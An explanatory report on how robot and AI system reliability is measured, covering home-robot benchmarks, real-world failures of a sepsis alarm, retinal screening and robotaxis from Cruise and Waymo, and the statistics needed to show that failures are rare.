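The robot chapter of Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, a yearly survey of progress in AI, gives success rates of 89.4% on RLBench, a set of short tasks for a simulated robot arm, and 12.4% on BEHAVIOR-1K, a set of longer household activities in virtual homes. The BEHAVIOR-1K figure counts only activities that the robot completed in full. It comes from simulation, but some press reports presented it as the success rate of robots in real homes.

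Part of the gap between the two scores comes from task length. If a robot succeeded at 89.4% of steps and its failures were independent, it would complete about 12% of 19-step chores. The scores come from different systems on different tasks, so this is only an illustration, but it shows how a robot can be fairly good at short movements and still fail most long chores.

Figure's 56% does not show that robots do better in real homes than in simulated ones. Figure picked three chores and trained a version of its model for each. A wider range of longer activities would probably have lowered its score. A simulation can also get friction or the folds of a duvet wrong, which might make a task easier or harder than it is in reality.

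The AI Index also reports a 64% success rate on ResponsibleRobotBench, which counts a run as a success only if the robot completes the task safely. This is the most relevant of the three scores for a robot that works around people, but it doesn't show how many of the failed 36% of runs were dangerous and how many just accomplished nothing useful.

### General-purpose models in control of robots

The robots described so far all ran on policies that their developers had trained to produce movements. Since OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, researchers have also tried using general-purpose AI models to direct robots. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (Grid Robotics, 2026) reports that within weeks of the release, such systems matched or beat specially trained policies on many robot benchmarks. In one early evaluation, Astra did so without extra training on the tasks.

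If someone asks one of these systems for the red cup, the general-purpose model plans how to find the cup, grasp it, carry it and put it down. For each stage, the model can call a separate program, such as one that locates objects in a camera image or a trained policy that grasps them. It can also write a short program itself or send a target position directly to the arm. In every case, faster control software moves the joints and keeps the robot steady. The model checks the result after each stage. If a camera shows the cup still on the shelf, the model can have the robot view it from another side and try a different grip.

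General-purpose models offer another way to handle unfamiliar homes. A policy trained on demonstrations can cope with a new kitchen if its training data were varied enough. A general-purpose model may never have controlled a robot in any kitchen, but its training covers a great deal about kitchens, so it can infer that a cup missing from the drawer might be in the cupboard.

A robot can choose the right action and still let a plate slip, though. A general-purpose model also takes time to compute its next action, so Grid Robotics proposes a separate, faster monitor that can stop the robot if a person walks into its path.

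Results for these systems are also hard to compare. Researchers have tested Astra on the RoboDojo benchmark with different information about the tasks and different limits on the number of actions. In another study, a system did much better when it could remember its earlier attempts, even with the same planning model and robot policy. A score may therefore depend as much on the software around a model as on the model itself. The reported gains are impressive for a few weeks' work, but they are benchmark scores and don't include a count of the chores a robot finished or failed in 30 strangers' homes.

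### A roboticist who underestimated the robots

Roboticist Benjie Holson included using a key in his set of everyday challenges for robots, which became known as the Robot Olympics. Epoch AI quotes his view that turning a key is "a crazy hard precision skill especially without any force sensing". A person can feel the key catch on the edge of the lock and adjust, but a robot without force sensors has to work out from camera images alone whether the key is in.

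Physical Intelligence's robots had an average success rate of about 52% on the challenges they attempted from a set chosen by Holson. Most of these challenges required less than nine hours of data each. Holson had chosen them for their difficulty before anyone had solved them, which guards against the suspicion that the company picked tasks its robots could already do. It also gives some weight to his later admission that he had underestimated what robots could do with vision alone.

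A robot that unlocks the front door only half the time is too unreliable to depend on, and Epoch AI found no evidence that the robot could use other locks. The result also doesn't show that robots can do without touch sensing. Figure has put touch sensors in its latest robot and cameras in its palms, and says that these let it pick out individual pills, which its robots could not do before. Vision may be enough for most chores but not for those where a mistake would cause harm.

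But anyone judging home robots from older evidence is likely to make Holson's mistake. In its review, Epoch AI described a Figure robot tidying the area around a sofa in what looked like a controlled setting, with no sign that it could do so elsewhere. By September 2026, Figure had taken its tidying robots into 30 homes they had never been in and published their failure rate.

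## Robotaxis and hospital software in conditions their tests missed

Hospitals and taxi companies have used AI in everyday work for longer than households have had robots, so researchers and regulators have had time to study how it fails there. Two well-documented hospital cases date from 2018 to 2020, and both products have changed since.

### A sepsis alarm in a Michigan hospital

Sepsis is a reaction to infection in which the body damages its own organs, and patients do better if they get antibiotics early. Epic, whose record-keeping software many American hospitals use, sells a model that repeatedly scores each patient's risk of sepsis and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold. Epic developed the model on about 405,000 patient encounters from three health systems and reported an *area under the curve* of 0.76 to 0.83. This measure is the chance that a patient who develops sepsis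 gets a higher score than one who doesn't, and random scores would give 0.5.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) checked the model at the University of Michigan's hospital in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*. They used records of 38,455 hospital stays from December 2018 to October 2019, and the area under the curve was 0.63. At the hospital's alert threshold, the results were as follows:

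| | Alert | No alert |
|---|---|---|
| Patient developed sepsis | 843 | 1,709 |
| Patient did not | 6,128 | 29,775 |

The alarm missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases, and staff would have had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. It was right in 80% of stays, but an alarm that never went off would have been right in 93%, because few patients get sepsis. It flagged only 183 sepsis cases that staff had not treated promptly with antibiotics.

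The patients came from a different hospital and later years than those in Epic's data. Wong and colleagues also defined sepsis by official clinical criteria, while Epic used billing codes, so part of the gap may come from the different definitions. Epic objected that hospitals tune the alarm before using it. Tuning the threshold trades missed cases against false alarms, but it can't change the area under the curve, which covers all thresholds.

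Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) report in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* that the Michigan hospital switched the alarm off in April 2020 because the pandemic had changed its mix of patients, which was causing false alerts.

In 2022 Epic overhauled the model, changing its definition of sepsis and advising hospitals to train it on their own patients. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested the original version in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*. When they used only scores from before doctors had begun to suspect sepsis, the model did about as well as a coin toss. It had apparently been picking up signs of the doctors' suspicions, much as the skin cancer network relied on doctors' ink marks.

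### Eye screening in eleven Thai clinics

Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness, and Thailand has few specialists to check the millions of people at risk. Google built a neural network that grades photographs of the retina. Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues (2019) tested it on 25,326 stored photographs from Thailand's national screening programme. The network caught 97% of the cases that needed referral, while the programme's graders caught 74%. It was slightly more likely than the graders to refer a patient unnecessarily. All the photographs in the test were clear enough to grade.

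*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) draws on observations of nurses using the system in 11 clinics. Only two of the clinics had a screening room that staff could darken, which helps the pupils to widen. The system rejected 393 (21%) of the first 1,838 photographs as too poor to grade. Uploads were also slow, and at one clinic a two-hour internet failure halved the number of patients that nurses could screen that day.

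Google had designed the system to reject doubtful photographs because a wrong "all clear" could lead to someone losing their sight. But under the original rules, each rejection meant referring the patient to a specialist, often at another hospital. Some patients would have had to take a day off work for the trip, so some nurses discouraged patients from taking part. If nobody had followed up the rejected photographs, and they were as likely as the others to show disease, the system would have caught about 77% of cases (0.79 × 0.97), hardly more than the human graders.

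Google changed the procedure so that specialists first reviewed the rejected photographs alongside the patient's records. In a later trial with 7,651 Thai patients, Ruamviboonsuk, Tiwari and colleagues (2022) found that the system caught 91% of sight-threatening cases, compared with 85% for specialists reading the same photographs. Brant and colleagues (2025) checked the system's results for about 4,500 patients in India, where clinics had used it for several years, and it had caught 97% of the most serious cases. These results suggest that the early trouble came mainly from lighting, internet connections and referral rules, which clinics and Google could change without a new neural network.

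### The Cruise collision

In 2023, Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, had permission to run driverless robotaxis in San Francisco and charge for rides. The cars had often encountered pedestrians. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigated and examined 1,113 reports of conflicts with pedestrians. According to NHTSA's *Automated Driving System* (2025), five of these conflicts ended in a collision, and three of those collisions caused injuries.

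Cruise had also designed its cars to either stay put or pull over out of traffic after a collision, depending on where the impact was and how severe it seemed. Pulling over was meant to bring the car to a safe state.

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan struck a woman on a pedestrian crossing and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the sequence from two investigation reports that Cruise commissioned.

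| Seconds before or after the Cruise car hit her | What happened |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | She stepped onto the crossing while the Cruise car was accelerating at about 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 | She left the Cruise car's lane; the car had reached about 13.5 mph |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph |
| −0.78 | She entered the Cruise car's lane, about 21.5 feet ahead of it |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car's software commanded it to brake and steer away |
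| 0 | The Cruise car hit her at 18.6 mph |
| +1.78 | The car stopped with her underneath |
| +1.83 | The car began to pull over |
| +8.8 | The car stopped for good, having dragged her about 20 feet |

The robotaxi would have missed her if it had started braking when she entered its lane. Its software had predicted that her path and the Nissan's would cross, but it did not account for a possible collision between them. After the Nissan hit her, the software tracked her only intermittently. The robotaxi finally braked for an object in the road that the software had not identified.

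The software then misclassified the collision as a side impact and began pulling the car over. One of the car's side cameras showed her lower legs throughout. Cruise's remote staff connected within five seconds, but the car was already moving. It stopped only because her body made a front wheel slip, which triggered a fault response. Otherwise it might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

Some Cruise employees called the scenario an "insane hypothetical". That partly excuses the first impact, since many human drivers would also have failed to brake in time, but it is a poor defence of the dragging. Cruise's own technical investigators conceded that an attentive driver would have known the car had hit something and would have checked before driving on. They found no broken hardware or software. Koopman takes this as a sign that the design was inadequate for the situation, and recommends that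 after a collision a car wait briefly for remote staff before moving.

California suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October, after learning that the company had failed to disclose the dragging promptly. Cruise paused all its driverless cars two days later, then recalled the software in 950 vehicles. Cruise said in its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) that with the update, the car would have stayed where it was. Cruise later shut down its robotaxi business, so the update was never tried in a large driverless service.

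The same document estimates that the fault could cause a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 to 100 million miles. A small test fleet might never have such a collision. At that rate, a fleet that drives 50 million miles a quarter, as Waymo's now does, would have one every two and a half weeks to six months.

### School buses after a software update

Waymo's driving system had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). In the United States, drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, because children may be crossing. That September, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped beside such a bus, then drove around its front and down the other side while students were getting off.

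Waymo's cars have features that stop them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), these features did not cause this problem until a release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour. After that, cars that had stopped for a school bus sometimes drove on because the software calculated that they were in the bus's way. Waymo's checks before the release evidently missed this.

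Waymo installed a correction in all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November and filed a recall in December. It knew of 12 traffic citations for the behaviour and no collisions. But the violations continued, and the Austin school district had counted 19 by early December. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* quotes the district's complaint that five came after Waymo wrote to reassure it about software updates. By late January, the district had counted 23.

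At least one later violation had a different cause. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. It sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered no, and the car drove past the bus. Five human drivers also passed it. These preliminary findings are from the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

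Waymo told CBS News, in *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, that it was confident its cars behaved better around school buses than people do, noting that human drivers in Austin had once committed more than 10,000 school-bus violations a year. That may be true, but people also drive far more miles in Austin than Waymo does. A fair comparison would require knowing how often each group met a stopped bus, and Waymo's statement gave only "thousands" of encounters a week nationwide.

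On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether Waymo's correction had worked. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo finished installing it. Waymo says it has had no citations since March 2026. If so, its later changes may have worked, although citations cover only violations that somebody records and reports.

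### San Francisco without traffic lights

Waymo had prepared its cars for broken traffic lights. The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and sometimes send a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to go. This works well when one junction loses power.

On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic signals across much of San Francisco, and the city's emergency department advised people to stay at home. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but so many sent requests for confirmation at once that a backlog built up. Some cars waited at junctions for a reply and added to the traffic jams.

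Each request was reasonable by itself, but trouble arose because the power cut made many cars send requests to the same group of remote workers at the same time. Bryant Walker Smith, a specialist in the law of automated driving, noted on Stanford CIS that some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis. He suggested that such a jam may be difficult to clear if the company treats each car as independent. A test with one car at one dark junction could not have revealed either problem.

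Waymo told its cars to park and brought them back to depots in waves. According to Smart Cities Dive, it later began updating the cars to give them more information about regional power cuts. California has since adopted rules that let local emergency officials declare temporary zones that driverless cars must leave or avoid, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. These zones would help in a fire or flood, but officials would need time to declare them.

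### Floods, roadworks and a freeway ban

Waymo filed four more recalls in 2026, all for situations that most drivers meet only occasionally.

| Filed | What the cars did | Waymo's first response |
|---|---|---|
| May | Slowed but did not stop for deep water on faster roads | Kept cars away from such roads when flooding was likely |
| June | Entered closed construction zones on freeways | Stopped freeway driving |
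| November | Entered and continued along closed freeway lanes | Stopped freeway driving again |
| November | Responded wrongly to people directing traffic by hand | Updated the software |

In the flood that led to the May recall, an empty car detected water that might be too deep on a road with a 40 mph limit and drove into it at a reduced speed, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Waymo narrowed the conditions in which its cars may operate the same day, which was much faster than developing a way for them to handle floods.

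Problems with roadworks have been harder to fix. Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025. Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* quotes its co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov calling freeway driving "very easy to learn but very hard to master". Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall* (2026) reports that by June 2026 the company had recorded at least 13 cases of its cars entering closed freeway sections in Phoenix and San Francisco. Waymo suspended freeway driving, made changes and resumed.

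On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a closed construction zone on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on a San Francisco freeway. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling its cars there an "imminent hazard". CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports the department's statement that these incidents came after Waymo had taken corrective action for similar ones in May. Waymo then suspended freeway driving in other states too. Nobody was hurt in the California freeway incidents.

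Waymo's recall about hand signals followed a collision. One of its cars was obeying a police officer's directions when something briefly blocked its view of the officer, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The Cruise software had also lost track of a person who was still there, in otherwise very different circumstances.

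### Waymo's crash rate and that of human drivers

Waymo's cars nevertheless crash much less often than human drivers. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) gives the company's figures for the 271.3 million miles its cars had driven with nobody at the wheel by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers, which is 82% fewer. It had 95% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death. It had 15 injury crashes between vehicles at junctions, where human drivers would have had about 404.

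Waymo calculates the human crash rate from police crash reports and estimates of the miles people drive in the same areas, and adjusts it for the places and types of road where its cars operate. It counts crashes regardless of who was to blame. It also raises the human rate to account for injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* puts this correction at 32%. The correction is open to dispute, but without it Waymo's rate would still be about three-quarters below the human one.

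Waymo's comparison of its own cars with human drivers deserves some suspicion. The best check on it comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US car insurers. Its researchers examined about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* explains that they had to exclude minor bumps that a human driver would never have reported. That left 64 crashes, or 1.28 per million miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the human rate as 4.06, so Waymo's was 68% lower. Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, very close to the company's own figure.

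In Austin, Waymo's overall crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers. This is weak evidence that the cars are worse there, because there were only 64 crashes across all the cities and the Austin figure probably depends on a few of them. It is still a reason not to assume that the average holds in every city.

One of several objections critics have to the comparison, reported in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), is that human drivers include distracted people in old cars without automatic emergency braking. Some of Waymo's advantage may therefore come from brakes and sensors that a new human-driven car could also have. This matters to anyone claiming that the software drives better than a person, but less to a pedestrian, who shares the road with the cars people actually drive.

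A collision in Santa Monica in January 2026 shows how hard it is to choose the right comparison. A girl ran out from behind a double-parked car near her school, and a Waymo car hit her, causing minor injuries. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports Waymo's claim that its car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact, and that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. The 14 mph figure comes from Waymo's own model, which assumes that the driver was in "this same situation". A careful parent who knew that school was about to start might already have been driving more slowly. NHTSA is investigating how Waymo's cars are supposed to behave near schools at such times.

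The comparison also leaves out freeways. According to Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním*, it includes almost no snow and can't fully allow for differences in the time of day. Waymo has not driven far enough to give a separate figure for deaths. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, considers current crash reporting too poor for monitoring a large expansion of driverless cars, even though his institute's results favour Waymo.

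Koopman's objection, that overall safety figures can understate unusual failures, is the most relevant to the incidents of 2025 and 2026. The 12 school-bus citations and the cars stuck at dark signals do not affect Waymo's rate of injury crashes, because nobody was injured. The freeway incidents would be excluded even if someone had been. By the mixture formula, a rare condition could be extremely dangerous and still hardly change the average. Suppose one mile in 100,000 involved a confusing situation, and Waymo's cars had an injury crash in one of every 100 such miles. They would be more than 2,500 times as dangerous there as an average human driver is overall, but adding these crashes to Waymo's record would raise its rate only from 0.67 to 0.77 injury crashes per million miles, still about 80% below the human rate.

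Waymo's cars can therefore perform well on average and still fail in strange ways. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) also reports that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling, based on the newspaper's own analysis of federal data. California's regulator barred the cars from freeways until the company could show that they handle construction zones and emergency vehicles, but let them continue carrying passengers on city streets.

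## How many trials it takes to show that failures are rare

Robotics researchers often test a policy ten times and report how many attempts succeeded. Nine successes is a 90% success rate, but a much better or much worse robot could easily have produced the same result. Statisticians express this uncertainty with a *95% confidence interval*, a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in at least 95% of experiments.

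The exact interval excludes every success rate that would make the observed result too unlikely. A robot with a true success rate of 55.5% would succeed nine or more times in only 2.5% of such experiments, so lower rates are excluded. A robot with a true rate of about 99.7% would fail at least once in only 2.5% of them, so higher rates are excluded too. The interval runs from about 56% to 99.7%. A robot at the bottom of that range fails nearly half the time, and one at the top fails about once in 400 trials.

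*RoboLab* (2026), a simulated benchmark, uses a common shortcut to calculate the margin of error. For a rate near 90% over ten trials, the shortcut gives a margin of 19 percentage points either way, so the range extends to an impossible 109%. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, recommends the exact method or the similar Wilson interval for rates near 0% or 100%. *RoboLab* advises at least 100 runs of a task before drawing conclusions about it.

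Even 100 runs per policy can be too few to tell which of two policies is more reliable. *DynamicManip* (2026) gives Wilson intervals for the success rates of simulated robots that react to moving objects. On a goal-blocking task, the interval was 88% to 97% for a policy trained on 50 demonstrations and 79% to 92% for one trained on 200. The extra demonstrations may have made the policy worse, but two equally good policies would differ this much about one time in ten.

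According to *Physical AI*, it takes about 356 trials of each policy to reliably distinguish one that succeeds 60% of the time from one that succeeds 70% of the time. Robotics teams usually run between 10 and 60. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of work on robot hands, quotes Kress-Gazit and colleagues, who warn of a significant risk that "many robotics papers are measuring statistical noise".

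### The rule of three

When failures are rare, the best result a tester can hope for is a long series of trials with no failures. If a robot fails at a rate *f* and its trials are independent, its chance of getting through *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *f*)*ⁿ*. The highest failure rate still compatible with a clean series, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *f*)*ⁿ* = 0.05.

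Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *f*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small *f*, ln(1 − *f*) is close to −*f*, and so

*f* ≈ 3/*n*.

If a robot has folded 300 towels without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. This estimate comes from the *rule of three*, which divides 3 by the number of trials completed without a failure.

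| Success rate to show | Clean trials needed | Trials needed if one fails | Clean trials at one a night |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | about 300 | about 470 | 10 months |
| 99.9% | about 3,000 | about 4,700 | 8 years |
| 99.99% | about 30,000 | about 47,000 | 82 years |

A robot that only just meets a target of 99.9% success will probably fail the test, because it has only a 5% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. To have an 80% chance, it must fail no more than about once in 13,400 attempts. The maker therefore needs either a robot that fails about one-thirteenth as often as the target allows, or a longer test that permits a few failures.

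These numbers are large but achievable. A hundred robots that each lifted a dummy ten times an hour would finish 30,000 lifts in 30 hours. Showing that the robots were as reliable as the Oklahoma ambulance crews, who had one mishap in about 5,600 patients, would take roughly 17,000 lifts without a mishap. The harder problem is that patients may stiffen or grab at the bed rail, which a dummy doesn't do.

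### 275 million miles without a death

Driving needs far more evidence, because human drivers cause so few deaths per mile. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report from the US research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock took the American figures for 2013: 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. They then calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to support three claims.

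| Claim, at 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the human one, if none occurs in the test | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate is known to within 20%, if it is about the human one | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is lower than the human one, if it is truly 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

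The 275 million miles also come from the rule of three, as 3 divided by 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance, and about 500 years to cover the 11 billion miles in the last row. Kalra and Paddock concluded that before selling rides, companies could not show by test driving alone that their cars would kill fewer people than human drivers do.

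A larger fleet gathers evidence faster. At its current 50 million miles a quarter, Waymo covers 275 million miles in less than a year and a half, though 11 billion would take it more than 50 years. A larger improvement also takes fewer miles to show. By RAND's formula, a fleet with half the human death rate would need about 1.1 billion miles, or under six years at Waymo's pace. Waymo has already driven far enough for a meaningful comparison of injuries, but passengers and pedestrians were exposed to any risk from its cars while it gathered the evidence.

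### One catastrophic failure in a billion hours

Engineers faced this problem with airliner flight software long before robotaxis. Critical systems on civil aircraft are usually required to have less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argue in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that this requirement is reasonable, because a system that just met it would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

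Showing that failures are extremely rare can take longer than anyone can test. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. One copy of the system would run for more than a million years, on average, before it failed. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait for the first failure would be 114 years.

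Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar result by asking what a reasonable observer should believe. Someone who starts with no opinion about a program and sees it run for *t*₀ hours without failing should put the chance of a further *t* hours without failure at

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, there is an even chance of another 1,000 and a 10% chance of another 9,000. An observer who starts with a favourable opinion, based on the designers' record or methods, could end up more confident. But an observer who expects a million hours before the first failure after testing for only 1,000 must have expected nearly that many before the test.

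Fixing faults as the test finds them does not solve the problem either. The faults that cause errors most often show up first, so each repair tends to bring less improvement than the last. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. Butler and Finelli projected the improvement of six experimental programs to the point where each would be reliable enough for the ten-hour flight. Finding the last fault that had to be fixed would have taken 45,000 to 680,000 years, depending on the program.

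The software may still be reliable. Some complex systems have excellent records over many years of use, but Littlewood and Strigini argue that nobody could have known beforehand that they would. Looking back in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they wrote that their basic message still held, but objected to readers who had taken from it a fixed numerical limit for all software. The limit depends on the system and on how much evidence its makers can collect.

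A lifting robot that must succeed in 99.9% or 99.99% of its lifts has a much less strict requirement than the airliner's. Testing alone could show that one version of its software meets this requirement in one room, but real robots get software updates and work in many rooms.

### New software and new homes

A good test record may not hold after a software update. Waymo's August 2025 release led some of its cars to pass stopped school buses. Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to the harm a bad repair can do, and that the only direct way to trust a repair is to run the new version for a long time without a failure.

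If a maker treats every version as a new product, the count of clean trials goes back to zero with each update. A thousand home robots that each lift one person a night perform 30,000 lifts a month. If none fail, that is enough to show 99.99% reliability, though the maker will have tested the robots on its customers. If it also updates them monthly, the evidence will be out of date as soon as it is complete.

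Starting again from zero is too strict when an update changes only the colour of a status light. But nobody has a good measure of how similar two pieces of software are, so a maker can't easily tell how much of the old evidence still counts. A maker's record of safe updates also helps less than it seems to. If the last *n* updates were all safe and nothing else is known, Littlewood and Strigini's formula puts the chance that the next one is safe at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten safe updates, the next one still has a 1 in 12 chance of being unsafe.

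The confidence interval assumes that the trials are independent and come from the same mix of situations as later use. Repeated trials in one home don't meet these assumptions if the robot will be used in new homes, because they all share the same lighting, furniture and floor. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a simulated benchmark for factory robots, makes the same point about consecutive jobs in a single run. Each job starts from whatever the last one left behind, so counting jobs as separate trials overstates the evidence, and testers should count runs instead.

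For home robots, the natural unit to count is the home. Figure's 237 successes in 420 trials across 30 homes would give a 95% confidence interval for the success rate of about 52% to 61% if the trials were independent. In the extreme case where a robot always succeeds in some homes and always fails in others, the 420 trials give only as much information as 30 independent trials, one per home, and the interval widens to about 39% to 72%.

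The effect is more serious for rare failures. Suppose a robot completes 3,000 trials without a failure, 100 in each of 30 homes. By the rule of three, its failure rate appears to be below 0.1%. But only 30 homes were tested, so by the same rule, up to one home in ten could have something, such as a mirrored wardrobe, that makes the robot fail every time. To show that fewer than one home in 1,000 is like this, the maker would need to test about 3,000 homes, though a few trials in each would be enough.

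The test homes must also resemble customers' homes. Trials in rented homes near San Francisco cannot bound the failure rate in a Scottish farmhouse, no matter how many the maker runs. The problem extends beyond movement. When ElMallah and colleagues moved a model from one simulated house to ten others, it passed far fewer tasks in the new ones.

### Stopping a comparison early

Developers often need to know only whether a new policy is better than the old one, and they can find out with fewer trials if they may stop as soon as the answer is clear. However, an engineer who runs 20 trials of each, finds no clear winner and adds 20 more is more likely to get a false result, because there are two chances for one to occur. Ordinary tests do not account for this because they assume the number of trials was fixed in advance. *Sequential tests* are designed to account for repeated checks of the results.

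Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, describe a sequential test for comparing two policies. The engineer first chooses an acceptable rate of false results and a maximum number of trials. After each pair of trials, one with each policy, the engineer uses a precomputed rule to decide whether to declare a winner or continue. If the engineer reaches the maximum without enough evidence, the test ends without a winner. The test needed up to 32% fewer trials than earlier sequential methods.

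A later test, from Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, is simple enough to follow by hand. The engineer starts with a score of 1 and runs both policies. Each run gets a mark between 0 and 1, which can include partial credit for an unfinished task. The engineer then multiplies the score by

1 + *ξ* × (new policy's mark − old policy's mark),

where *ξ* is a number between 0 and 1 that the engineer sets from earlier results only. If the score reaches 20, the new policy wins. When the new policy is in fact no better, the score has no tendency to grow, and its chance of ever reaching 20 is at most one in 20. With *ξ* fixed at one half, a trial in which only the new policy succeeds multiplies the score by 1.5, so eight of these in a row would settle the matter (1.5⁸ ≈ 25.6).

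In the best cases, this test needed 70% fewer trials than fixed-size tests. Part of the reduction came from counting partial credit, which a plain success rate leaves out.

Sequential tests save far fewer trials when failures are rare. If the old policy fails once in 1,000 lifts, nearly every pair of trials is a tie and leaves the score at 1. The score can at most double in one trial, so reaching 20 takes at least five failures of the old policy, or about 5,000 lifts with each policy on average. Both tests also assume independent trials under the same conditions, so a laboratory result may not hold in a kitchen.

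### Simulation checked against real trials

Simulated trials take little effort to run, but they are imperfect evidence about real ones. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) addresses how to combine a few real trials with many simulated ones and still get a valid confidence interval. One approach is to run some set-ups both in simulation and in reality, then use the difference in results to correct the simulator.

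Suppose a robot succeeds in 95% of 10,000 simulated runs. An engineer then runs 100 set-ups both in reality and in simulation, and the robot succeeds in 90 of the real runs and 94 of the simulated ones. The simulator overestimates the success rate by four percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 91%.

How much precision the simulator adds depends on how often simulated and real outcomes agree for the same set-up. If they disagree in eight of the 100 pairs, the corrected estimate is about as precise as one from 114 real trials without a simulator. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* reports needing up to a quarter fewer real trials when agreement is strong, and no fewer when simulated and real outcomes are nearly unrelated.

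Pairing simulated trials with real ones is useful for estimating a middling success rate, but 100 real trials still cannot prove 99.99% reliability. Even if simulation and reality agreed in all 100 pairs, by the rule of three they could still disagree in up to 3% of cases, and some of these could be drops that the simulator never produces. Littlewood and Strigini make a related point about conventional software in their 2011 article. Faster computers have made enormous simulated tests possible, so the doubt is now about the test equipment and the program that checks each answer rather than the number of trials.

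### Hard cases and near misses

A tester can also create rare conditions deliberately. Suppose one plate in 1,000 is wet and greasy. A robot would have to handle about 300,000 plates at random to meet 300 of these, but an engineer can prepare 300 in a few days. If the robot drops none of them, its failure rate on greasy plates is below about 1%. Since only one plate in 1,000 is greasy, these plates add less than about one failure per 100,000 plates to the overall rate.

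To do this calculation, the engineer must have thought of greasy plates and know how common they are. It gives no bound on failures from situations the engineer didn't list. Reliability is easier to show for bridges, because a beam that holds twice its normal load will usually hold the normal load too. Littlewood and Strigini note that software lacks this continuity, and often fails on a particular combination of inputs that is no more "stressful" than similar combinations. For example, a robot that can handle a greasy plate may still drop a dry one with an unusual pattern.

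Near misses are more common than accidents, but counting them doesn't reduce the number of trials needed to show that accidents are rare. Suppose a robot's grip slips in 30 of 3,000 lifts, without a drop. By the rule of three, at most about 10% of slips end in a drop. Slips happen in 1% of lifts, so the drop rate is at most about 0.1%. Applying the rule directly to the 3,000 lifts without a drop gives the same limit.

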